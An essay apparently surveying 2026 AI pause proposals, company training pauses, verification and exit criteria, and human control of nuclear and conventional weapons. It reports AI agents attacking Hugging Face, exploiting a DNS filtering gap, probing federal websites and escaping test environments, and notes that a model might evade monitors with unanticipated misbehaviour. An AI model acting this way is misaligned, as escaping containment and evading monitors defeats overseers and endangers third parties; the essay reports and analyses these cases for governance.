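In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter. It asked all AI labs to pause training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to use the time to write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. It called for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. More than 30,000 people signed the letter.

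No leading lab stopped, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced a new AI company, xAI, that July. The letter included no way to tell whether an unfinished model was more powerful than GPT-4, and no plan for what would happen if six months passed without agreed rules. At a summit in Britain that November, governments acknowledged that AI might cause catastrophic harm but didn't impose a moratorium.

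The institute's second appeal, in October 2025, had no time limit. Tens of thousands of people called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that developers would keep it safe and under control, and until the public strongly supported building it. The ban would not affect today's products. But the statement didn't specify who would judge whether either condition had been met, and nobody can predict which training run will produce superintelligence.

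### MIRI's draft treaty

The MIRI researchers who wrote *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in November 2025 wanted to show what such a ban could look like in practice. They would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limit compute instead:

- Below 10²² operations, anyone may train a model without permission.
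- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who check that the code uses only methods on an approved list.
- Above 10²⁴, training is illegal, apart from exemptions for uses such as medical AI and self-driving cars.
- Models that already exist may receive up to 10²³ operations of further training. Many of them are public, so governments can't recall them but can try to stop people from improving them much.

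These thresholds are consistent with the rule that clusters of up to 16 H100s may stay unmonitored. Under the drafters' assumptions, such a cluster needs about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴.

Governments would have 120 days to find every larger cluster and bring it into a registered site. Owners of big data centers could leave their chips in place, while owners of smaller clusters might have to move theirs to a larger facility and use them remotely. Governments would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. They could also limit how many new chips factories make, to keep breakout time from shrinking.

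The research restrictions cover better ways of training general-purpose models, training across scattered sites, and more efficient AI chips. Inspectors would interview researchers and track where they work. The drafters think this is feasible because the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But they accept that a few people using ordinary computers to work on an entirely different approach to AI would be much harder to find.

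The United States and China would run the treaty through a council in which each has a veto, and other powerful countries could join later. This might persuade both to sign, but it creates two problems.

MIRI's draft requires the council's unanimous approval for surprise inspections, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a surprise inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote against it. MIRI's draft partly makes up for this with asylum for whistleblowers and each country's own spying. Still, a country that suspected cheating and couldn't get an inspection would have to choose between sanctions, sabotage and an attack on the data center. The draft allows force as a last resort without the council's prior approval, though the council reviews each use.

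The drafters want the compute limits to be hard to loosen, but the veto also makes them hard to tighten if algorithms improve despite the research ban. The treaty's director could lower a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it.

The treaty has no end date. The drafters suggest conditions for lifting its restrictions, including several years of success in solving alignment problems (making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend), expert agreement that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to build the next systems. They leave the details open, so the treaty text sets no binding conditions for ending the restrictions, which would continue until both countries agreed to change them. The whaling moratorium similarly continues because there is no three-quarters majority to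 end it. The drafters think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they want governments to prepare for decades in case it isn't enough.

A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but only after giving up or disabling its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. The drafters admit that this goes beyond the withdrawal terms they could easily find in past treaties. It would be a lot to ask of a country that had already decided the treaty was against its interests. They also accept that there is no political will for the agreement yet, and sketch a gradual path toward it. The United States and China would start with a joint declaration and some information sharing, then add secure hotlines and advance notice of large training runs.

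### Plan A and the superintelligence bill

The AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, would let development continue longer before a pause. In its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, governments reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. The six years between the agreement and the pause would give inspectors time to practice, and safety researchers would have more capable models to study during the pause. But a cheater starting from those models would be closer to superintelligence than one starting from today's, so inspectors would have less time to catch it.

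These dates come from a story, and governments could hardly write them into a treaty without knowing how fast AI will advance. In Plan A, international coordination also comes before serious domestic regulation, but AI Futures Project's later *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that in reality it may be good to start with domestic regulation.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to a November article in the magazine Reason, the bill would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. American courts could enforce such a law without a new treaty body, but only against people within their jurisdiction. The bill would criminalize today's AI, according to the article's headline. Any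 ban that tries to stop development well short of superintelligence by listing its early signs runs that risk.

Congress has not passed the bill, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it after the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Casar said in November that a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement was a priority for the next Congress.

### Amodei's plan to slow down without stopping

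Amodei's September 2026 essay responded partly to an attack on the AI company Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6–12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed three steps:

1. AI companies give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.
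2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult, presumably because of competition law, so governments would have to help.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei (2026) followed this on 30 November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed five principles for American legislation: mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Companies would assess a frontier model before training it and before using it internally. The government could block training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. States could pass stricter laws, and complying with the federal law would not protect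 a company from lawsuits.

This would be a series of possible pauses, each triggered by a particular model, instead of one long halt. Amodei still calls a general pause "infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Anthropic would therefore judge for itself when a full halt was needed, and he doesn't say what evidence would change its mind.

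Judging by Amodei's own estimates, a slowdown in the United States alone probably won't be enough. In September he hoped to gain an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities. In November he wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese companies didn't slow down, a one-year American delay would use up the whole lead. They might slow down too, because they learn from American models and need American chips, and Amodei supports tighter chip controls. But a two-year delay would probably require China's cooperation, which he expects to be the hardest step.

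The AI Futures Project makes a similar objection in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), which argues that making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead. The group favors pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating a deal such as Plan A or MIRI's treaty. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

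This plan's weak point is that it may leave too little time to negotiate. SALT I took two and a half years to negotiate, and New START took about one. With a lead of 6–12 months, the United States might have to decide whether to restart before diplomats had agreed on what to count. An early pause might still be worth trying if it made Chinese leaders take the danger more seriously, but it is a guess that they would interpret it that way.

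### Whether companies should set their own pace

Anthropic's strategy depends on the idea that a leading company can pull its rivals toward safer practices, partly because Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this happens, but objects that Anthropic's standards are still far too low for superintelligence and that its racing to stay in front encourages others to race too. He thinks careful engineering may be enough for today's systems but doubts it will be for much more capable ones.

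A commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, defends Anthropic with rough numbers. Suppose AI has an 80 percent chance of going well if Anthropic builds it quickly, but only 60 percent if a competitor does. Stopping alone would then make things worse, even though a 20 percent chance of disaster is terrible. The arithmetic is right, but every lab that considers itself more careful than its rivals can make the same argument, and they can't all be right. The argument supports common rules better than it supports trusting any one lab.

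Lifland expects that letting a government block models would cause "many huge problems", but he prefers it to trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work. Amodei partly agrees, since he is asking for a law. In September he admitted that although Anthropic's safety reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

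### What OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026

OpenAI first halted development in July, after the Hugging Face attack became public. In early August it slowed work on a model called Astra because it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). By 18 August it had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety work (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both the attack and the early evidence about Astra.

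Two weeks later OpenAI concluded that Astra did reach the critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* defines that level as the ability, with the right tools, to find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Reaching it required OpenAI to add stronger safeguards. OpenAI had both set the threshold and judged whether the model had crossed it.

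OpenAI's second pause followed a smaller incident. On 20 September an agent working on a search task found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and used it to reach a public chatbot. The Chinese newspaper 北京商报 reports in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026; roughly, "OpenAI pauses frontier model training again") that an automatic monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes and human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped training its latest models, evaluating them and running them with tools, while ChatGPT and its other public services carried on. It also abandoned the training run in which the incident happened.

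OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that it was reviewing unexpected behavior by its agents on federal websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to have to pause again. Training restarted on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that by then OpenAI had tightened security and cut off internet access during frontier training.

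But OpenAI didn't announce the restart until 23 October. Anyone relying on its public statements would have thought the pause lasted four weeks, though the company had been training again for most of that time. A rival that had stopped its own training in response would have lost three weeks. An agreement between companies would need much faster reporting.

Anthropic also paused nonessential training during the summer and moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, after finding three cases in which its models had escaped from test environments, according to 北京商报. It then postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to better protect the weights and improve the model's alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay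 and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates from a model that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. They could both be right, because Anthropic may lose sales by releasing its model six weeks late, but its researchers keep improving their methods and can use them when training starts. Under Lifland's model, Anthropic's experiment of waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for capability research would have a larger effect, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company kept it up.

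Another commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked how anyone could tell a real delay from an ordinary gap between training runs, when the chips would be busy with reinforcement learning anyway. Outsiders can't tell from Anthropic's announcement. A reply suggested an employee would expose a fake pause. That is plausible if the company lied outright, but less so if the schedule just happened to suit it.

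### Who could check

Embedded evaluators are the best answer so far. Anthropic's October 2026 announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, describes an arrangement in which six METR staff have access similar to an employee's, and compares them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, describes arrangements with METR and three other organizations. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

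Evaluators with this sort of access could probably tell whether a company had really postponed a pretraining run. They can't order a pause, though, and they are there because the companies invited them. A bank can't send its examiners away if it dislikes their findings, but an AI company presumably could, with some damage to its reputation, until a law like the one Amodei wants exists.

The US government has encouraged these arrangements without demanding a slowdown. Amodei writes that the 29 September 2026 White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators. Days earlier, President Trump had said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

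### Which exit criteria are testable today

| Exit criterion | Source | Can anyone test it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Models have no internet access during training | OpenAI's September pause | Yes, by trying to connect |
| A fixed waiting period has passed | Anthropic's 14-day experiment | Yes, with access to usage records |
| The weights are secure | Anthropic's delay | Partly, since testers can find holes but can't prove there are none |
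| Monitors catch misbehavior | OpenAI's proposed ceilings | Partly, for kinds of misbehavior that testers think of |
| The public supports it | 2025 statement | Yes, once somebody decides whom to ask and how much support is enough |
| Scientists agree that it is safe | 2025 statement | Agreement yes, safety no |
| Alignment research has succeeded for years | MIRI's draft | Not yet |
| The risk to the public is acceptable | Amodei's legislation | No |

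Monitoring is the most promising of the partly testable criteria. Suppose evaluators plant 300 examples of misbehavior and the monitor catches all of them. A monitor that misses 1 percent of such cases would catch all 300 only about 5 percent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the true miss rate is probably below 1 percent. But the result applies only to misbehavior like the planted examples, and a model trying to avoid detection would look for something the evaluators hadn't thought of.

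Scientific consensus is easy to measure by survey, and there is clearly none at present. MIRI's draft cites a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. The 2025 statement sets no threshold for consensus. Even near-unanimity would be less reassuring if the experts had studied only models too weak to resist them.

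Lifland accepts that governments can't yet assess risk well enough to avoid contested judgments when they decide whether to block a model. The AI Futures Project prefers to cap the compute that companies use for AI research, because inspectors can check a cap without first agreeing on how dangerous a model is. Somebody still has to decide when to lift the cap, though.

Most of the criteria people can test today concern containment, a safeguard of the same kind as the weakened bacteria that let biologists resume work in 1975. Containment is less dependable for a model like Astra, which can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and might find one in the system that contains it.

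## Keeping nuclear launch and other critical decisions in human hands

Even without a pause to limit AI's capability, governments can refuse to let it make certain decisions, however good it gets. Nuclear launch is the best-established example, since seven of the nine countries with nuclear weapons have endorsed human control over it in some form. But they gave up very little, and none of them can check what the others have programmed. These governments have been much less willing to accept such limits where a machine's speed could win battles.

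### From the warning sensor to the launch order

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. A missile from a submarine near the coast might take 10 or 15. A country that wants to retaliate before the warheads land has to complete most of the following steps in that time.

| Step | What happens | Who or what does it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Satellites spot the heat of a launch, and radars later track the warheads | Machines |
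| Processing | Computers filter the signals, count missiles and predict where they will land | Machines |
| Assessment | Officers compare the sensors and judge whether the attack is real | People, with help from computers |
| Advice | Commanders brief the leader and present prepared options | People, using plans that computers helped to prepare |
| Decision | The leader chooses whether and how to respond | People |
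| Transmission | A coded order goes out, and launch crews check that it is genuine | Machines carry it, people check it |
| Launch | For American land-based missiles, two officers in an underground control center, miles from the silos, turn keys together | People start it, machines do the rest |
| Flight | The missile guides itself, and nobody can call it back | Machines |

Machines have therefore run both ends of the chain for decades, and the argument about AI concerns the middle. The US Defense Department describes a person as "in the loop" if a weapon can attack only targets that the person has selected and authorized. Someone "on the loop" can stop the weapon but doesn't have to approve each attack.

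People in the chain between warning and launch have caught serious mistakes. In November 1979, data from a training exercise got into American warning computers, which showed a massive Soviet attack. Seven months later, a faulty chip produced more false warnings. Both times, officers checked the satellite and radar data directly and found no sign of an attack.

### Perimeter, the Soviet "dead hand"

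The Soviet Union automated much more of the chain with a system called Perimeter, which entered service in 1985. Soviet leaders feared that a sudden strike on Moscow would kill them before they could order retaliation. David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009) and the accounts of Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on the system, describe roughly this sequence:

1. In a crisis, the leadership switched the system on. The rest of the time it could not launch anything.
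2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, such as flashes, shock waves and radiation.
3. The system checked whether its links to the General Staff in Moscow still worked.
4. If it detected explosions and the links were dead, it passed the authority to launch to a few officers in a deep bunker.
5. The officers could then fire command rockets, which would fly across the country broadcasting launch orders. Surviving missiles would take off without any action by their own crews.

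In a test in November 1984, the signal from a command rocket launched an unarmed missile in Kazakhstan.

People who worked on Soviet weapons disagree about step 5. In interviews with an American contractor in the early 1990s, some described a system that would launch by itself once its sensors detected an attack. The missile designer Viktor Surikov said he had worked on a fully automatic version, but that the military leadership had rejected it. Yarynich insisted that the bunker crew made the final decision, and he thought an officer there might well refuse to launch, since retaliation would no longer save anyone.

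Part of the disagreement may be over the word "automatic", which could mean that no leader had to give the order or that no human did. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement, because most of the evidence comes from the memories of former insiders. If Yarynich was right, even a government with a strong motive to remove people from the chain did not remove them all.

Perimeter may also have made a mistaken launch less likely. A leader who trusted it to retaliate after his death could wait to see whether a warning was real. Automating retaliation after an attack is therefore less dangerous than automating the response to a warning, but it could still start a war if the system registered an earthquake and a broken cable as an attack.

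### What Petrov added, and what people get wrong

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet bunker that received data from warning satellites. The computers reported one American missile launch and then four more, and rated the warning as highly reliable. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm, because he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he knew the satellite system was new and had flaws, and ground radars had detected nothing. The satellite system had misidentified sunlight on high clouds as missile exhaust.

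He was probably right to doubt the computers, as a calculation with made-up numbers shows. Suppose the system gives one false alarm a year and never misses an attack, while the chance of a real surprise attack is 1 in 1,000 a year. An alarm is then 1,000 times as likely to be false as real. If half of all false alarms would show only a few missiles, but just 1 in 100 real attacks would start with so few, the odds that such an alarm is false rise to 50,000 to 1. International tension would lower these odds by making an attack more likely, and Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier.

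Programmers could have put this reasoning into the software, but nobody had thought to, and Petrov could apply it himself. He was only one step in the chain, though, and his superiors might have reached the same conclusion. He later put the chance that the attack was real at about even. He had technical training, and he thought that some of his colleagues would have passed the warning on.

Human decision-makers also make terrible mistakes. In 1983, Soviet officers chose to shoot down a Korean airliner carrying 269 people. In 1988, the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner carrying 290. The crew believed it was diving toward them, although the ship's computers had correctly recorded that it was climbing.

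When a machine gives advice, people often stop checking for themselves, a habit psychologists call automation bias. In a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students monitored instruments in a simulated cockpit. Those without a computer aid noticed 97 percent of the important events, while those with one noticed only 59 percent of the events it failed to point out. When the aid made a wrong recommendation, about two-thirds of them followed it, even though other instruments showed the mistake.

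Experts are less likely than novices to follow a machine's wrong advice, but they still often do. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions they were told came from an AI. The least experienced readers were right about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82 percent to about 45 percent. Military crews have less time to decide than radiologists do. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries misidentified two allied aircraft as enemy missiles or threats, and the crews fired, killing three airmen.

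### What the nuclear powers have promised

Britain promised in June 2022 to keep "human political control" of its nuclear weapons regardless of how it used AI. That August it joined the United States and France in committing to keep people involved in every action critical to "informing and executing" decisions about nuclear use. The Biden administration put similar language into its nuclear policy in October. In May 2024 an American official, Paul Dean, asked China and Russia to follow, according to The News' *US urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control nukes*. China did so on 16 November 2024, when presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

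The commitments collected in the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* differ in how much of the nuclear decision-making process they cover.

| Commitment | What people must control |
|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and carrying out the decision |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | The decision |
| US defense act for fiscal 2025 | Carrying out the president's decision |
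| India, February 2026 | The decision |
| Russia, 2026 | Unclear, though human judgment must play "a decisive role" |
| United States, May 2026 | Informing and carrying out the decision |

Pakistan has said it supports the principle and has urged the nuclear powers to endorse it. Of these versions, only Congress's has a basis in statute, but it is a statement of policy that AI "should not compromise" the principle, and it sets no penalty. It also does not cover the information a president receives before deciding.

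Despite this agreement, no nuclear-armed country voted for the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution proposed by Mexico. The Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems and urged nuclear states to publish policies ensuring that AI would not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. The resolution passed on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. Argentina and Burundi had also opposed it in committee, according to *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* (Bjertén and Varella, 2025).

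France, the United Kingdom and the United States repeated their own commitment to human control in their *Explanation of vote* (2025) but complained that the resolution did not give enough weight to AI's potential benefits. Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the issue among themselves before the General Assembly did. Pakistan, by contrast, objected that the resolution missed risks outside the command systems. *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, from the Singapore research institute RSIS, suggests that the opponents wanted to prevent even a nonbinding resolution from creating expectations about their behavior. That seems right, since they were willing to promise what they already did but not to let other countries define the promise or ask for details.

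In June 2026 the US Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill with a stricter rule, which would forbid using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, and the draft faced an uncertain path through Congress (Liang, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). In early December, 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons also called for human control of nuclear weapons, but the nuclear powers did not attend their conference (Periódico Zócalo, *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares*, 2026; roughly, "75 countries ask to keep nuclear weapons under human control").

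### Why this restraint was cheap

Handing the launch decision to a machine would save a few minutes. Those minutes matter little to a country with missile submarines at sea, because the submarines can survive a first strike and retaliate hours or days later.

Leaders also want to keep the power to launch nuclear weapons for themselves. From the 1960s the United States fitted many of its nuclear weapons with coded locks, largely so that its own officers or allies couldn't use them without permission. A president who won't let officers use a weapon without permission is unlikely to let a program control the whole arsenal.

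A leader whose software starts a nuclear war by mistake can expect retaliation against his own capital and would probably die in it. An AI company, by contrast, can leave other people to bear much of the harm from an accident.

These reasons apply whatever other countries do. If Russia let a machine launch its missiles, the United States would have more to fear from Russian software, but automating its own launches would not make it safer. Each country can therefore keep humans in control without trusting its rivals to do the same, whereas a pause on AI development would require that trust. This is a large part of why the principle has survived without a treaty, and it makes the principle a poor precedent for giving up something that a rival could use to get ahead.

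Governments that fear losing their leaders or weapons in a first strike give up more by keeping launch decisions in human hands. The Soviet Union built Perimeter because of that fear. A 2022 North Korean law requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the country's command system, though this could mean that officers have advance orders, not that a computer decides. In 2019 two American defense scholars, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued that faster missiles might leave the president too little time and proposed an American system that used AI to respond, but the idea found little support. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's AI center, writes that launch decisions should remain "the sole domain of human leaders".

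Handing nuclear launch decisions to AI offers less benefit than most other uses of AI. A company that lets AI run its AI research, for example, gets results sooner and may never notice what it lost by leaving people out.

### Why it is hard to rely on

No country can verify another's promise to keep people in control. Nuclear command systems are among a government's most closely guarded secrets, and the difference between a program that advises and one that launches may be a few lines of code. Inspectors would learn almost nothing from seeing two officers at a console, and the country could change the software after they left. Verification is harder than for most dual-use technology because inspectors have no physical objects to count.

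Governments haven't agreed on what the promise means, either. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), finds little clarity about terms such as "human control" and "human-in-the-loop". Russia opposes putting the phrase "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that it has no clear legal definition. According to the Arms Control Association, the major nuclear powers were not discussing how to apply or enforce the principle as of July 2026.

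Meanwhile, AI is entering the steps that precede a launch decision. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, describing AI and machine learning in March 2026 as "now integral" to its mission of interpreting large streams of data. This doesn't mean that AI recommends nuclear strikes, but it could come to shape a decision that a person still formally makes.

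Suppose an AI combines satellite and radar data, reports a 97 percent chance of attack, and offers the president three responses, all of them strikes. The president has six minutes and picks one. A human made the decision, as every commitment requires, yet the AI determined nearly everything about it. Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) raises the concern that such menus may omit more creative ways to defuse a crisis. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that AI can cause escalation whether or not humans remain in the loop.

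Combining the data could also remove a safeguard. American warning officers look for confirmation from two different kinds of sensor. If satellites and radars each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of showing a false attack on a given day, and they fail independently, the chance that both do so on the same day is 1 in a million. If one AI interprets the data from both, a single error by the AI could affect both readings, and the chance of a false confirmation could be much closer to 1 in 1,000.

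Testing can't fully solve this. As RSIS points out, there is little data for training or testing AI on nuclear attacks, so a system that does well in simulations may fail in a real crisis. Officers would also struggle to learn when to distrust it, because they would never see it handle a real attack.

The American, British and French wording from 2022 offers some protection here because it covers the information behind a decision. It is also closer to what people in the loop used to do. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* cites a description in which they checked and analyzed data from the warning systems and also made the launch decision. Petrov did that checking, and a rule that protects only the final decision would allow a government to replace him with software.

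Some remedies don't depend on defining human control. Arms Control Today suggests adding automated "firebreaks" to block AI-enabled actions that lead to nuclear escalation, and ending plans to launch a counterattack promptly. Giving up prompt launch would probably help more, because a leader with six minutes to decide mostly has to accept the AI's work, and a day would allow time to ask people to check it.

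### Conventional weapons, where speed pays

Militaries have long had some conventional weapons that can fire by themselves. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, can find, track and shoot at an incoming missile without an order for each shot, because sailors may have only seconds to react. Radio jamming is another reason to automate weapons, since a drone that loses contact with its pilot has to find the target itself or miss.

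The Senate committee's draft would ban AI from nuclear launch decisions but allow it to apply lethal force with conventional weapons under "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). That phrase already appears in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, and Liang notes that it has lacked a clear definition. The committee would require that people be able to supervise and shut off such weapons, while urging the military to "maximize uses" of the technology.

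The Trump administration wants fewer restrictions. On 5 June 2026 the president told the Pentagon to remove "unnecessary barriers" to deploying AI quickly and gave it 90 days to update the directive, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Earlier in the year the Pentagon took coercive measures against Anthropic, which refused to drop contract terms barring the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is due to start operating by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026).

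Most countries would like international limits on autonomous weapons. In November 2025, a UN General Assembly committee voted 156 to 5 for a resolution intended to move toward negotiations on these weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). A year later, 163 states voted in favor, according to the campaign's *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

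The countries that make the weapons matter more, and any of them can block a deal in the separate Geneva talks, which work by consensus. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, the participants agreed to start drafting rules. They have two years to do it and left open whether the rules will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat, and Russia also resisted binding rules. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes the result as a softened agreement to go on talking. It is a small step forward because negotiators now have a mandate to write a text, but the governments with the most to give up haven't committed to any limits.

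The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 shows what militaries would give up by keeping strike decisions in human hands. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reported that Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. If 20 officers had shared the work around the clock, each could have spent nearly half an hour on a target, but two officers would have had less than three minutes.

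One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so nobody outside it can say how much the AI contributed. Outdated intelligence can mislead human planners too, although a faster process leaves less time to notice that it is outdated.

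Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision on such strikes and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in this one. If he is right about the procedure, a person approved the strike on the school, and requiring human approval did not prevent it.

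## Bans on particular capabilities and uses, compared with a general halt

Requiring a person to approve an attack changes who makes the decision, but the army still has the weapon. Governments have also banned particular weapons and procedures while leaving related technology alone. These narrow bans have a far better record than anything resembling a general halt. But the ones that lasted covered things few people badly wanted. Similar bans on AI would also do little about a system that its developer can't control.

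### Blinding lasers

Armies have long used lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. By the early 1990s several were also developing lasers that could destroy a soldier's eyesight from far away. A Chinese company advertised one, the ZM-87, in 1995. The US Army was preparing to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could blind people, although its official targets were enemy gunsights.

Sweden and Switzerland proposed a ban on blinding laser weapons in 1986, and the International Committee of the Red Cross spent years gathering medical and military evidence for one. The US Defense Department dropped its opposition in September 1995 and canceled a rifle-mounted laser soon afterwards. On 13 October, countries meeting in Vienna adopted the ban as a protocol to an existing treaty on conventional weapons. More than 100 countries have since joined the protocol.

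The protocol forbids armies to use laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently, or to supply them to anyone. The blindness must be irreversible and severe, roughly vision worse than 20/200 in both eyes. Armies may keep all other military lasers, even ones that blind someone by accident, as long as they take feasible precautions.

The 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons prohibits lasers designed to blind people, but it leaves armies with the capability, since a powerful laser rangefinder can also blind. The ban has no inspectors. Even so, nobody has documented an army blinding enemy troops on a large scale in the three decades since. In the best-known suspected breach, North Korean troops reportedly aimed a ZM-87 laser at two American helicopters in 2003.

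Armies lost little by complying with the ban on blinding lasers, because they could already shoot the people they would have blinded. Most hadn't yet bought the weapons or trained anyone to use them. They could also keep dazzlers, which blind people only temporarily. American troops in Iraq used dazzlers to stop cars at checkpoints.

### Human reproductive cloning

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. She was the only live lamb from 277 attempts. Within a year European governments had drawn up a treaty against cloning people, and dozens of countries eventually passed bans. A British law of 2001 made it a crime to place a cloned embryo in a woman's womb, while licensed laboratories could still clone embryos for research. The legal line is clear because a doctor either implants the embryo or doesn't.

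The United States has no federal law against reproductive cloning. But the Food and Drug Administration claimed authority over it in 1998, the government won't fund it, and scientific societies condemn it, so a doctor who tried it would risk their career.

Related research continued. A team in Oregon made stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013, and Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018. Nobody has produced evidence of a cloned baby, although a company linked to a UFO religion claimed in 2002 that one had been born. Demand was always small, since infertile couples had other options and animal experiments suggested that many pregnancies would end in miscarriage or deformity.

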